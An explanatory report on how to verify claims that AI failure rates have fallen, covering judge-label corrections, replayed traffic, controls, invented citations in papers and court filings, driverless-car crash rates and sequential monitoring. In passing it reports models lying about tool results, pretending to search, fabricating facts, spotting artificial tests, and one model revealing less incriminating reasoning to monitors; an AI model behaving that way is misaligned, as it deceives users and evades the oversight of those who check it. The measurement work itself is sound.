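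Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The table applies their formulas to a true rate of 1%, the same judge (90% sensitivity and 99% specificity), 1,000 random human labels and unlimited judge labels.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
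|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±0.72 |
| PPI | ±0.64 |
| PPI++ | ±0.47 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than using the human labels alone, because the uncertainty about the judge's false alarms outweighs the benefit of its million extra labels. PPI++ does help, and is as precise as about 1,700 human labels alone. If the judge's specificity were 99.9%, the PPI++ margin would shrink to ±0.27 points, so improving the judge can be worthwhile before buying more human labels.

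Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen for some purposes. They show that PPI becomes biased when the human-labelled responses have a different mix of good and bad from the responses under study. Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, so old human labels can be reused. But a claim of decline is most in doubt when the judge may have changed or may treat the new model differently. Labelling a fresh random subset from each period removes the need to assume that the judge's error rates stayed the same, and PPI++ then makes better use of those labels than Rogan–Gladen does.

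Using the same human labels to correct an LLM judge's scores for two models can reverse the result of comparing them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind, with an interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and weakening the claim when that accuracy is poor or differs a lot between the models.

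### A better model or different requests?

Even if every sampled response is labeled correctly, we may learn that users encounter fewer failures without learning why. The usage mix, meaning the proportions of different kinds of task and user, may have changed. Suppose a service fails in 1% of ordinary chats and 10% of legal research requests. If each makes up half of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 5.5%. If chats then grow to 80% of traffic, the overall rate drops to 2.8%, even though the model fails as often as before on each task.

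Standardisation removes the effect of such a shift by recalculating both rates as if the mix had stayed the same:

> standardised rate = Σ (fixed share of each task × failure rate on that task)

With the original 50/50 mix, the second period's rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, which is still 5.5%. Suppose the model's failure rates also fall by a fifth, to 0.8% on chats and 8% on legal research. The actual rate then falls by 59%, from 5.5% to 2.24%, but the standardised rate falls by 20%, to 4.4%. Both figures are correct, but the 59% fall in the service's average rate includes the effect of the shift towards chats, while the 20% fall reflects only the change in the model.

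When some tasks improve more than others, the estimated improvement depends on the chosen task mix. If failures halve in chats but stay at 10% in legal research, the standardised rate falls by 4.5% with the old 50/50 mix and by 14% with the new 80/20 mix. Both figures are valid, so the analyst should choose the mix in advance or report both. A lawyer can look only at the rate for legal research, which hasn't changed.

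The method only adjusts for differences that the categories capture. Legal research may have become easier because users now ask about famous cases instead of obscure ones, and a single "legal research" category would not capture that change. Finer categories help, but each contains fewer labelled failures. A task that nobody gave to the old model has no earlier rate to compare with, which is a growing problem for AI agents that take on new kinds of work with each release.

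### Keeping some users on the old model

A concurrent control accounts for differences that nobody thought to measure. The company randomly assigns a share of its traffic to the old model and the rest to the new one, then samples and labels responses from both groups. News events, holidays, changes to the judge and an influx of students affect both groups alike. If the new model's failure rate is lower by more than chance would explain, changing the model caused the difference.

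Companies already do something similar when they release software. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a "canary" release, in which perhaps 10% of live traffic goes to a new version and the same automatic system scores both versions. Engineers at Alibaba compare error rates and abnormal outputs in a limited rollout with those of the version already in service, and the release is paused if the new version does worse. Such a rollout provides a good control only if users are assigned to versions at random. If paying customers or volunteers get the new model first, the groups differ from the start.

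The small group doesn't have to limit precision, because labels usually cost more than traffic. A service with a million relevant responses a month could keep 5% of them on the old model and label 4,700 from each group, well under the 50,000 available from the smaller one. Assigning users is better than assigning individual requests, because otherwise a conversation may contain answers from both models, and an error by one can cause errors in the other's answers.

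A control requires the company to keep the old model in service and some users to keep using it. Most rollouts last only until the company is satisfied that nothing has broken, which may not be long enough to detect a modest change in a rare failure. A control also compares only the models running during the experiment, so it can't show whether this year's service is better than last year's if nobody kept last year's model.

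### Replaying old requests

Companies can also have a new model answer requests that users sent to the old one, as OpenAI does to estimate failure rates in ordinary traffic. Both models answer the same requests, so a change in the usage mix can't explain a difference in their failure rates. Users never see the new answers. Williams and colleagues tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, had the next model write the reply, and used a fixed set of automatic judges to label it. After each release, they applied the same judges to the new model's real conversations to check the predicted failure rates.

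OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical replay forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the failure's real rate changed by at least that factor and replay could be compared with OpenAI's hard-case tests. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard-case tests did so in seven.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most rigorous because the researchers finalized them before looking at that model's real conversations. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses.

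| Failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Replay anticipated that lies about tools would triple. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by more than half, and they rose by 20%. Fabricated facts are the failure in this list closest to invented citations, and a company that had relied on the replay to announce a decline in them would have been wrong. The category covers only cases in which the model's private reasoning indicates that the information isn't true, so a false reference that the model treated as real would not count.

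Over all 20 categories, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. But they were better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot.

To find out why forecasts were wrong, Williams and colleagues replayed real requests to GPT-5.4 through the same model. The failure rates should have matched those from real use, but for some failures they differed greatly. Differences between the replay system and the live one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, due to changes in what people asked. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how the two systems generated responses, which they have since fixed.

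Until a replay reproduces real use closely, an analyst should replay the old model as well as the new one. The real rate of harassment rose from 56 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 63 with GPT-5.4. Replaying both models gave rates of 37.6 and 36.5, a fall of only 3%. Comparing GPT-5.2's real rate with GPT-5.4's replayed rate would have given a fall of 35%.

Replay reduces the problem of models recognising artificial tests. When asked whether conversations came from a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones, but for nearly all of those from conventional tests. Replay is much less useful for very rare failures. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The sample also left out business customers, software developers using the API, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

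Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and websites that may have changed. OpenAI uses another model to imitate the responses an agent would get from its tools. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. However, OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, it may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour, and the true fall could be smaller than a half.

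### Users who adapt to the model

People change what they ask once they learn what a model can do. Replay can't capture this, because its requests come from people who were using the old model. With a concurrent control, users in the new model's group can adapt, so the comparison includes the effect of this change.

The two methods can therefore disagree even when both are accurate. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate on both chats and legal research, and its users notice and bring it more legal work.

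| | Legal research share | Failure rate on chats | Failure rate on legal research | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, control group | 20% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| New model, replayed requests | 20% | 0.5% | 5% | 1.4% |
| New model, after users adapt | 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 2.75% |

Failures halved in the replay but barely changed in the comparison with the control group. Both results are correct, because the model is twice as reliable on any given task but its users run into failures about as often as before. Standardising the two groups to the same mix of tasks would reconcile the results. An early comparison with the control group would have favoured the new model more, because users take time to adapt, so the experiment has to run until their habits settle.

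### Replay without access to private traffic

Outsiders can estimate failure rates by replaying public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the failure rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic. Williams and colleagues report that estimates made this way were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replaying recent private conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

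That gives an outsider a rough idea of which failures are common, but it isn't enough to verify a claim that the rate of one has fallen by a third. The public conversations were least informative about failures involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll count fabricating facts among these failures, for which the errors in the estimates were about 37 times as large as for other failures.

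## Measuring failures from outside by the traces they leave

Outsiders can't sample a company's traffic, but some failures end up in documents that anyone can read. For example, an invented reference stays in a published paper, where anyone with a good bibliographic index can check it. Outsiders can therefore measure this failure without an AI company's help.

### References that match nothing

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, mostly from 2020 to August 2025. A reference missing from an index may still be real, because indexes have gaps and software misreads titles. The researchers therefore measured how far the share of references they couldn't match rose above its level before people used language models to write papers. They didn't try to decide which individual references were fake.

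Their software first searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries unlikely to be academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and counted those still missing as unmatched.

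The unmatched share stayed fairly stable until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. The estimate of invented references is the excess over baseline:

> excess over baseline = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

If 1.0% of references were unmatched before and 1.4% are now, the estimate is the difference, 0.4%. Errors that the software makes equally often every year cancel out.

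Tools that judge references one at a time are much too inaccurate for this job. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five of them on 104 hand-checked references. The tool with the fewest false alarms still flagged 20 of the 71 real references, or 28%, and missed 15 of the 33 bad ones. The test covered only three documents, but with a false-alarm rate anywhere near 28%, false alarms would far outnumber real failures when the failure rate is below 1%. People can check the flagged references, but that takes a lot of work. In *Testing Our Foundations*, researchers examined 464 candidates and confirmed 30 as invented.

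The table shows the results for August 2025.

| Repository | Field | References examined | Excess over baseline | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mostly physics, mathematics and computer science | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law and humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine, in journals | 19.2 million (a 10% sample of papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

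Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four repositories gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contain only a few, so a handful of fraudulent authors can't account for the rise.

Moderators and journals caught few of these references. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed moderation, which doesn't include a systematic check of reference lists. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

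### Testing the assumptions

The method assumes that without AI, the unmatched share would have stayed at its old level. It could have risen anyway, because recent papers cite recent work that may not have reached the indexes yet, and authors may cite more software and web pages than they used to. If the true baseline in the example above had risen from 1.0% to 1.1%, the excess would shrink by a quarter, from 0.4% to 0.3%. The same rise would barely affect the SSRN estimate, where the excess is 1.91%. The baseline could also have fallen if authors now use software that fixes their typing errors, which would make the estimates too low.

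Drift alone probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Papers whose wording suggests more AI use have more unmatched references, and so do the arXiv subfields where such wording is common (correlation 0.44). Slow indexing wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. Counting only references dated at least three years before the citing paper would be a further check, because the indexes have had time to add them.

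Matching by title alone misses references that pair a real title with invented coauthors, an error that newer models still make. The Google Scholar step also accepts a title if several papers consistently cite it, even without a record of the work itself. Invented references can spread from paper to paper, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as citations. As more fakes pass this check, the share of unmatched references could fall even if authors cite just as many fakes.

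The annual total also depends on four months that nobody measured. The August estimates add up to 12,738 invented references. If September to December were like August, those months contributed about 51,000, or 35% of the year's total. If they were 20% lower, the total would fall by only about 7%. The extrapolation doesn't look too high, since twelve months like August would give nearly 153,000, which is more than the annual total.

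The SSRN count of 767 invented references is less plausible. At a rate of 1.91%, it implies only about 40,000 references in total that month, but the dataset averages nearly 400,000 a month if it starts in 2020 like arXiv's. Many recent papers' references may not yet have reached Crossref, the registry that supplied them, in which case the rate could be right even though the count is far too low.

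### Evidence from 2026

In November 2026, a preLights commentary on Zhao and colleagues still described the May version, whose data end in August 2025. A different audit, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his coauthors, extends into early 2026. They checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

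The apparent 65% rise in the last step comes from comparing a whole year's average with a few weeks. If the rate climbed throughout 2025, it could have reached one in 277 by December and stayed there. The audit is good evidence that the rate hadn't fallen back by February 2026, and weaker evidence that it was still rising.

The two audits give very different rates of fabricated references. The Lancet team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about 1.4 per affected paper. At that average, with one paper in 458 affected and about 39 checked references per paper, the 2025 rate works out to roughly 0.008% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is over 30 times higher.

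Much of the gap probably arises because the Lancet team verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which an invented reference often lacks. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the system's precision as 91%, so about nine in ten of the references it flagged were fabricated. But Practical Neurology notes that the team didn't estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system found. The Lancet figure is therefore probably too low, and the other may be too high if the baseline drifted. The trend would still be right if recall stayed constant. But if newer models attach identifiers to invented references more often, the audit will catch a growing share of them and exaggerate the rise.

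### How models can improve while the published rate rises

Three things determine how many invented references authors submit:

> invented share of references = share of references taken from AI × fabrication rate of the models people actually use × share of fakes that authors fail to catch

Multiplying by the number of references in a typical paper gives invented references per paper. The numbers below are made up.

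| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of references taken from AI | 2% | 6% |
| Fabrication rate of the models in use | 10% | 5% |
| Share of fakes that authors miss | 30% | 40% |
| Invented share of references | 0.06% | 0.12% |

The models now fabricate references half as often, but the share of published references that are invented has doubled, because authors take three times as many references from AI and check them less carefully. Those two changes alone would have quadrupled the share, so the fabrication rate would have had to fall by 75% to keep it level.

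This explains how the published rate can be rising even though Queen and Zou found that recent models rarely invent citations. The studies' different dates also help explain the apparent contradiction.

The equation also gives a minimum fabrication rate in actual use. The other two factors can't exceed 100%, so if AI caused the whole excess on SSRN, the models used for those papers invented at least 1.91% of the references they supplied. If authors took a quarter of their references from AI, the models invented at least 7.6%, even if nobody caught any of the fakes. Many of these authors were evidently using models worse than the best available by then, or using models in ways that produced more fakes.

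None of the three factors has a good public measurement. AI use in writing is a poor proxy for the first, because researchers took up AI writing help in early 2023 but invented references rose most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this later rise may reflect the arrival of AI search and research assistants. A survey could ask researchers where each reference in a randomly chosen paper of theirs came from, though some would be reluctant to admit that AI supplied it. Drafts with a full editing history would be more reliable.

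To measure the second factor, AI companies could sample requests for scholarly references and check the answers. Outsiders could survey researchers about which models they use, including free and old ones, then test those models and weight the results by how often researchers use each one.

Measuring the third factor requires an experiment. Researchers could give authors reference lists containing known fakes and count how many remain in the finished draft. Authors who know they are being watched will probably check more carefully than usual, so the result would be a lower limit on how many they normally miss.

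A recent rule change could also separate the effect of carelessness from that of model quality. CERN Courier (2026) reports that people who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references, to arXiv now risk a year's suspension. People who post on bioRxiv have access to the same models, so if the excess falls on arXiv after the rule but not on bioRxiv, better models are an unlikely explanation. Some careless authors may post elsewhere instead, so an analyst would need to check whether the excess rises in other repositories.

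### Court cases that people happen to find

Lawyers cite invented sources too. In 2023 a court fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited at least six court decisions made up by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, collects decisions about such incidents from around the world in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. In 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129. The database listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-data company.

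A running total can only grow, so it could never show a decline. Counts by year are more useful. Vaquill found 14 American entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by early October 2026. But each count is a product of several factors:

> entries = filings × share with AI-invented material × share that someone catches × share that a court addresses in a decision × share that reaches the database

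The second factor depends on how many lawyers use AI, how often it invents material, and how often they check its output. Between 2024 and 2025 the count rose about 15-fold. If AI use, detection, judges' willingness to write about the problem, and the database's reach had each doubled, the count would have risen 16-fold with no change in the models.

All four could well have grown. Charlotin invites readers to send in cases and has built a tool that checks citations automatically. Judges know about the problem, and a federal appeals court cited the database in February 2026. Judges and opposing lawyers look harder because they have heard of other cases, which is the notoriety effect again.

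The entries also give little information about which models are responsible. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the tool is listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so readers can't tell whether it was an old free chatbot or the latest legal research product.

Charlotin does not claim to measure a rate, and says the database does not cover all fake citations. The database does prove that the failure still reaches courts. To find out whether it is becoming rarer, researchers could draw random samples of filings from two periods and look up every case cited in them. If one filing in 1,000 contained an invented case, detecting a drop to half that rate would take about 47,000 filings from each period. Software could do most of the lookups.

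### Driverless cars, where the miles are public

Driverless cars leave better traces than chatbots do. American operators must report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, so the count doesn't depend on people choosing to complain. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also publishes its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that studies of crash rates can cover only operators that publish their mileage.

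Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. Its benchmark for human drivers is 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower.

The benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts for a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported by dividing the police figures by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ from city to city, but even without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

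Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This weighting, introduced in October 2024, raised the injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles (Waymo release notes, 2025). A car with 0.8 injury crashes per million miles would have gone from 73% below the benchmark to 79% below it without driving any differently. The change seems reasonable, because busy streets are more dangerous for everyone, but percentages from before and after it can't be compared.

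### Has Waymo's own crash rate fallen?

The 82% reduction compares Waymo's crash rate per mile with that of human drivers, not with its own in earlier years. If both rates halved, the figure would still be 82%. Waymo's researchers found an 80% reduction over the first 7.1 million miles, and the company's analyses through December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 all give 82%. Waymo (2026) fairly describes this record as consistent.

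Each figure also includes all earlier miles, so it responds slowly to recent changes. Waymo pools the miles because smaller groups give less precise results. But anyone can subtract one edition from the next to isolate the period between them. The editions through December 2025 and June 2026 give enough detail to recover the crash counts for each city. The table leaves out Atlanta, which the earlier edition didn't include in its totals.

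| | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles, through 2025 | January–June 2026 | Human benchmark, through 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 (40 crashes) | 0.51 (12) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 (41) | 0.48 (14) | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 (34) | 0.82 (24) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Austin | 0.65 (7) | 0.39 (4) | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| All four | 0.71 (122) | 0.59 (54) | 3.9 | 3.3 |

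Waymo's crash rate was lower in all four cities in the first half of 2026 than through 2025, and 18% lower overall. There were so few crashes that the 95% interval runs from a 40% fall to a 13% rise. The human benchmark for the same miles also fell, by 16%. Most of that drop came from San Francisco, where Waymo had expanded its service across the Bay Area, presumably into places with fewer crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 81.7% below the human benchmark through 2025 and 82.1% below it in the first half of 2026, so nearly all of the apparent improvement could be due to where the cars drove.

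This calculation assumes that Waymo didn't revise its records of old crashes or the underlying human data between the two editions. The company's downloadable files would allow a more careful calculation.

In *Rise of the machines*, an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared earlier years and dealt with under-reporting differently. They read the reports on 736 crashes involving driverless technology and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 1.75 such crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, a fall of 33%, while the human rate barely changed. That is more encouraging, but Waymo had only 16 such crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, and the uncertainty interval for the change runs from a 62% fall to a 19% rise.

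Some larger declines are less trustworthy. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that reported incidents for all driverless cars fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The mileage is partly guesswork because it is scaled up from Waymo's figures using the company's estimated market share. In June 2025, the regulator also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes. Waymo (2025) warns that counts including minor damage aren't comparable across that date, but expects no effect on injury or airbag crashes. Teoh and colleagues had judged 78% of the earlier crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police, so a higher threshold could remove many reports even if the cars were no safer.

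Mismatched data can distort a trend even when the rules stay the same. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. The rate falls slightly over time, but the trend isn't statistically significant. Growth in driving outside California adds incidents without adding miles, which could hide a larger fall. A shift of driving towards California could also make the rate fall when driving hasn't become safer.

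Waymo now has enough miles to detect a large change in its injury rate but not a modest one. If the rate starts at 0.7 per million miles, reliably detecting a 50% drop takes about 67 million miles in each period. Detecting a 20% drop takes about 500 million miles in each period, which is more than two years of driving at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026.

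## Setting up monitoring that could show a decline

Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate because its crashes and miles are both on public record. A chatbot company could build a similar record for invented references, but it has to start before the period it wants to make claims about, because nobody can draw a random sample from conversations the company has since deleted.

### What to settle before the data arrive

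The company should first publish a dated definition of the failure and a plan for the analysis. The plan fills in the one-sentence template for the claim and specifies when the analyst will look at the results and what will count as a decline. Without a plan, the analyst can test many versions of the claim and find a decline by chance. Three units of exposure, two levels of severity and four groups of users give 24 versions. If nothing has changed and each version independently has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall, at least one will do so 46% of the time. Real versions overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 2.5%.

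The company next measures exposure by counting the relevant uses each week, in this case requests for sources. It publishes the count on a fixed schedule, even when the news is bad.

The audit should check responses at a constant rate and with constant care. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how closer monitoring of one group of patients can make a side effect look more common in that group. Similarly, a company that monitors less closely over time can make a failure look rarer. If its staff check 5,000 responses in one quarter and find 100 failures, then check 2,000 in the next and find 40, the number found has dropped by 60% while the rate is still 2%. Dividing by the number checked corrects for the smaller sample, but not for hurried checks. Labellers who get two minutes per reference instead of five will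 probably miss more fakes.

Complaint forms and requests for feedback should stay the same, because changing them can change the number of reports. If the company has to replace a form, it can show the new one to a random half of its users for a month. If that half sends 30% fewer reports than the other half, the company can divide later counts by 0.7 to make them comparable with earlier ones.

The company should archive every labelled response and mix some old ones into each new batch without telling the labellers. Suppose the labellers flagged 60 of 200 archived responses a year ago and flag 48 of the same 200 now. The labellers have become more lenient, and that alone could produce a 20% fall in the measured rate.

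Finally, the company needs a log of every change to the model, the judge, the search tools and the system prompt (the standing instructions it adds to each conversation). Each entry should give the time of the change and the share of traffic it affected. This log might have helped Anthropic's staff in August 2025, when they did not at first connect a jump in complaints with a routine change made the same day. For agents, the log should also cover the harness, the software that lets a model use tools. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

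### How medicine went beyond voluntary reports

Regulators have tried to learn more from the reports they already receive. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* tested an automatic check for sudden rises in reports to EudraVigilance, the European Union's database of suspected side effects. The check detected eight of 13 known past concerns, including all the manufacturing defects. It is useful, but it still depends on somebody suspecting that a medicine caused harm and reporting it.

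Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 2004, five years after its launch, when a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors had little reason to suspect the drug, because many people who take painkillers for arthritis are old enough for a heart attack to seem unremarkable. In 2007 the US Congress told the FDA to build a system that searches medical records for harm instead of waiting for reports, an approach called active surveillance. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot in 2009 and became fully operational in 2016.

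Insurers and health systems that take part in Sentinel convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. To check whether a drug causes a side effect, the FDA's coordinating centre sends the same program to each of them. The program finds people who started the drug, counts how many later had the side effect, and does the same for a comparison drug. The participants mostly send back summary counts. The FDA therefore learns how many people took the drug, which a database of spontaneous reports can't provide.

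An early use of the pilot shows the benefit and the limits of having a denominator. After dabigatran, a blood thinner, came on the market in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. In the pilot's data, new users of dabigatran had 1.6 gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for new users of warfarin, the older alternative. There had probably been so many reports because doctors were paying close attention to a new drug. But the comparison didn't adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of older patients did, and found more gastrointestinal bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, though less bleeding in the brain. An AI company that divides failures by exposure still has to check whether its users or their tasks have changed.

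AI companies could copy Sentinel's arrangement. Several would each use the same program to sample their own logs and count invented references under a shared definition, then report only the totals.

### Why weekly checks produce false declines

Active surveillance produces new data all the time, which tempts analysts to test for a change every week. Suppose a company labels 1,000 responses a week and the failure rate stays at 1%, so an average week has 10 failures. A one-sided test at the 5% level would call a week with four or fewer failures a significant decline. Chance produces such a week 2.9% of the time. Over a year of weekly tests, the company has a 78% chance of at least one false decline:

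> 1 − (1 − 0.029)⁵² = 0.78

Testing the accumulated total each week reduces false results, but not by enough. After 50 equally spaced tests at the two-sided 5% level, the chance of at least one false result is still about 32%, and roughly half of those results would be declines.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. One of them, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, works like this:

1. Choose the baseline rate and the lower rate worth detecting. Here they are 1% and 0.5%, or 10 and 5 expected failures a week.
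2. Score each week by how much better its number of failures, *x*, fits the lower rate than the baseline: score = (10 − 5) − *x* × ln(10/5) = 5 − 0.693*x*.
3. Add the score to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
4. Declare a decline when the total reaches 7.

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing *x* failures at the lower rate divided by the probability at the baseline rate. If nothing has changed, the combined ratio from any starting week has at most a 1 in *A* chance of ever reaching *A*. The running total can restart in any of 52 weeks, so the chance of a false alarm within a year is at most 52/*A*. A total of 7 corresponds to a ratio of *e*⁷, or about 1,097, which keeps that chance below 5%.

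In this invented example, the company improves the model after the fifth week.

| Week | Failures in 1,000 responses | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 10 | −1.9 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.9 | 7.8 |

The naive weekly test would have signaled a decline in week 4, before anything had changed, whereas the CUSUM did so in week 9. One good week alone can't trigger a CUSUM alarm, because even a week with no failures adds only 5 to the running total, which is below the alarm threshold. If the failure rate halves, the CUSUM takes about five weeks on average to detect it.

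The alarm is evidence of a decline but gives a poor estimate of its size. Weeks 6 to 9 average 4.5 failures, which suggests a fall of 55%, but the alarm is more likely to come after weeks that happen to have few failures. A sample taken after the alarm gives a fairer estimate. The 5% guarantee holds only if the company knows the baseline rate accurately and all variation between weeks is due to chance. Williams and colleagues found large swings between weeks under a single ChatGPT model, so a real programme would need a higher threshold based on past swings, or a concurrent control.

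Researchers who monitor vaccines in the United States developed a related method, the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which doesn't require choosing the size of the change in advance.

### Algorithmovigilance

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, propose a similar system for AI in healthcare. The informatics researcher Peter Embi had suggested the name in 2021. They adapt five practices from drug safety:

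- Hospitals would test a system again after approval, at other sites and at later dates.
- Patients, clinicians and developers could all file case reports, which would record the system's version, the other software involved and the events that led up to the error.
- Hospitals would use common terms for data and models, so that analysts could combine their reports.
- Investigators would try to reproduce each error, then remove or replace parts of the system to find the cause.
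- Each system would come with a list of its known failures, graded by seriousness and frequency.

The last practice would help most in verifying claims of decline. European drug leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and "uncommon" if it affects between 0.1% and 1%. A chatbot whose rate of invented references fell from 2% to 0.5% of requests would move from "common" to "uncommon", and the developer would have to publish a rate with a denominator to justify the change. The case reports would have all the weaknesses of spontaneous reports about drugs. The paper only proposes such a system and has no results showing whether it would work.

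Monitoring AI differs from monitoring drugs in three ways, two of which favour AI. A tablet will have the same contents next year, but a company can change a model overnight without renaming it. Balendran and colleagues note that AI systems are much easier to update than drugs, and that their performance depends on more of their surroundings. A report that gives only the product's name is about as useful as a drug report that omits the dose. Reports need to include the exact version and the time, which the company can match to its change log.

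The first advantage AI monitoring has over drug monitoring is that investigators can safely rerun the prompt that produced a failure. A doctor who suspects that a drug caused a symptom can stop the drug and see whether the symptom goes away, but giving it again could hurt the patient. An AI company can send the same prompt to the old and new models 200 times each without harming anyone. If the old model invents a reference in 60 of the 200 attempts and the new one in 6, the fault has become much rarer on that prompt. Rerunning a task in which an agent deleted somebody's files requires a safe copy of the original environment.

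The provider's servers also record every request, whereas Sentinel has to infer from pharmacy records that a patient took the pills. But developers of open models have no such record when the models run on other people's computers.

### Estimating how many failures people report

With a random audit, a company can measure the share of failures that users report instead of guessing it:

> share reported = verified reports ÷ (exposure × failure rate in the audit)

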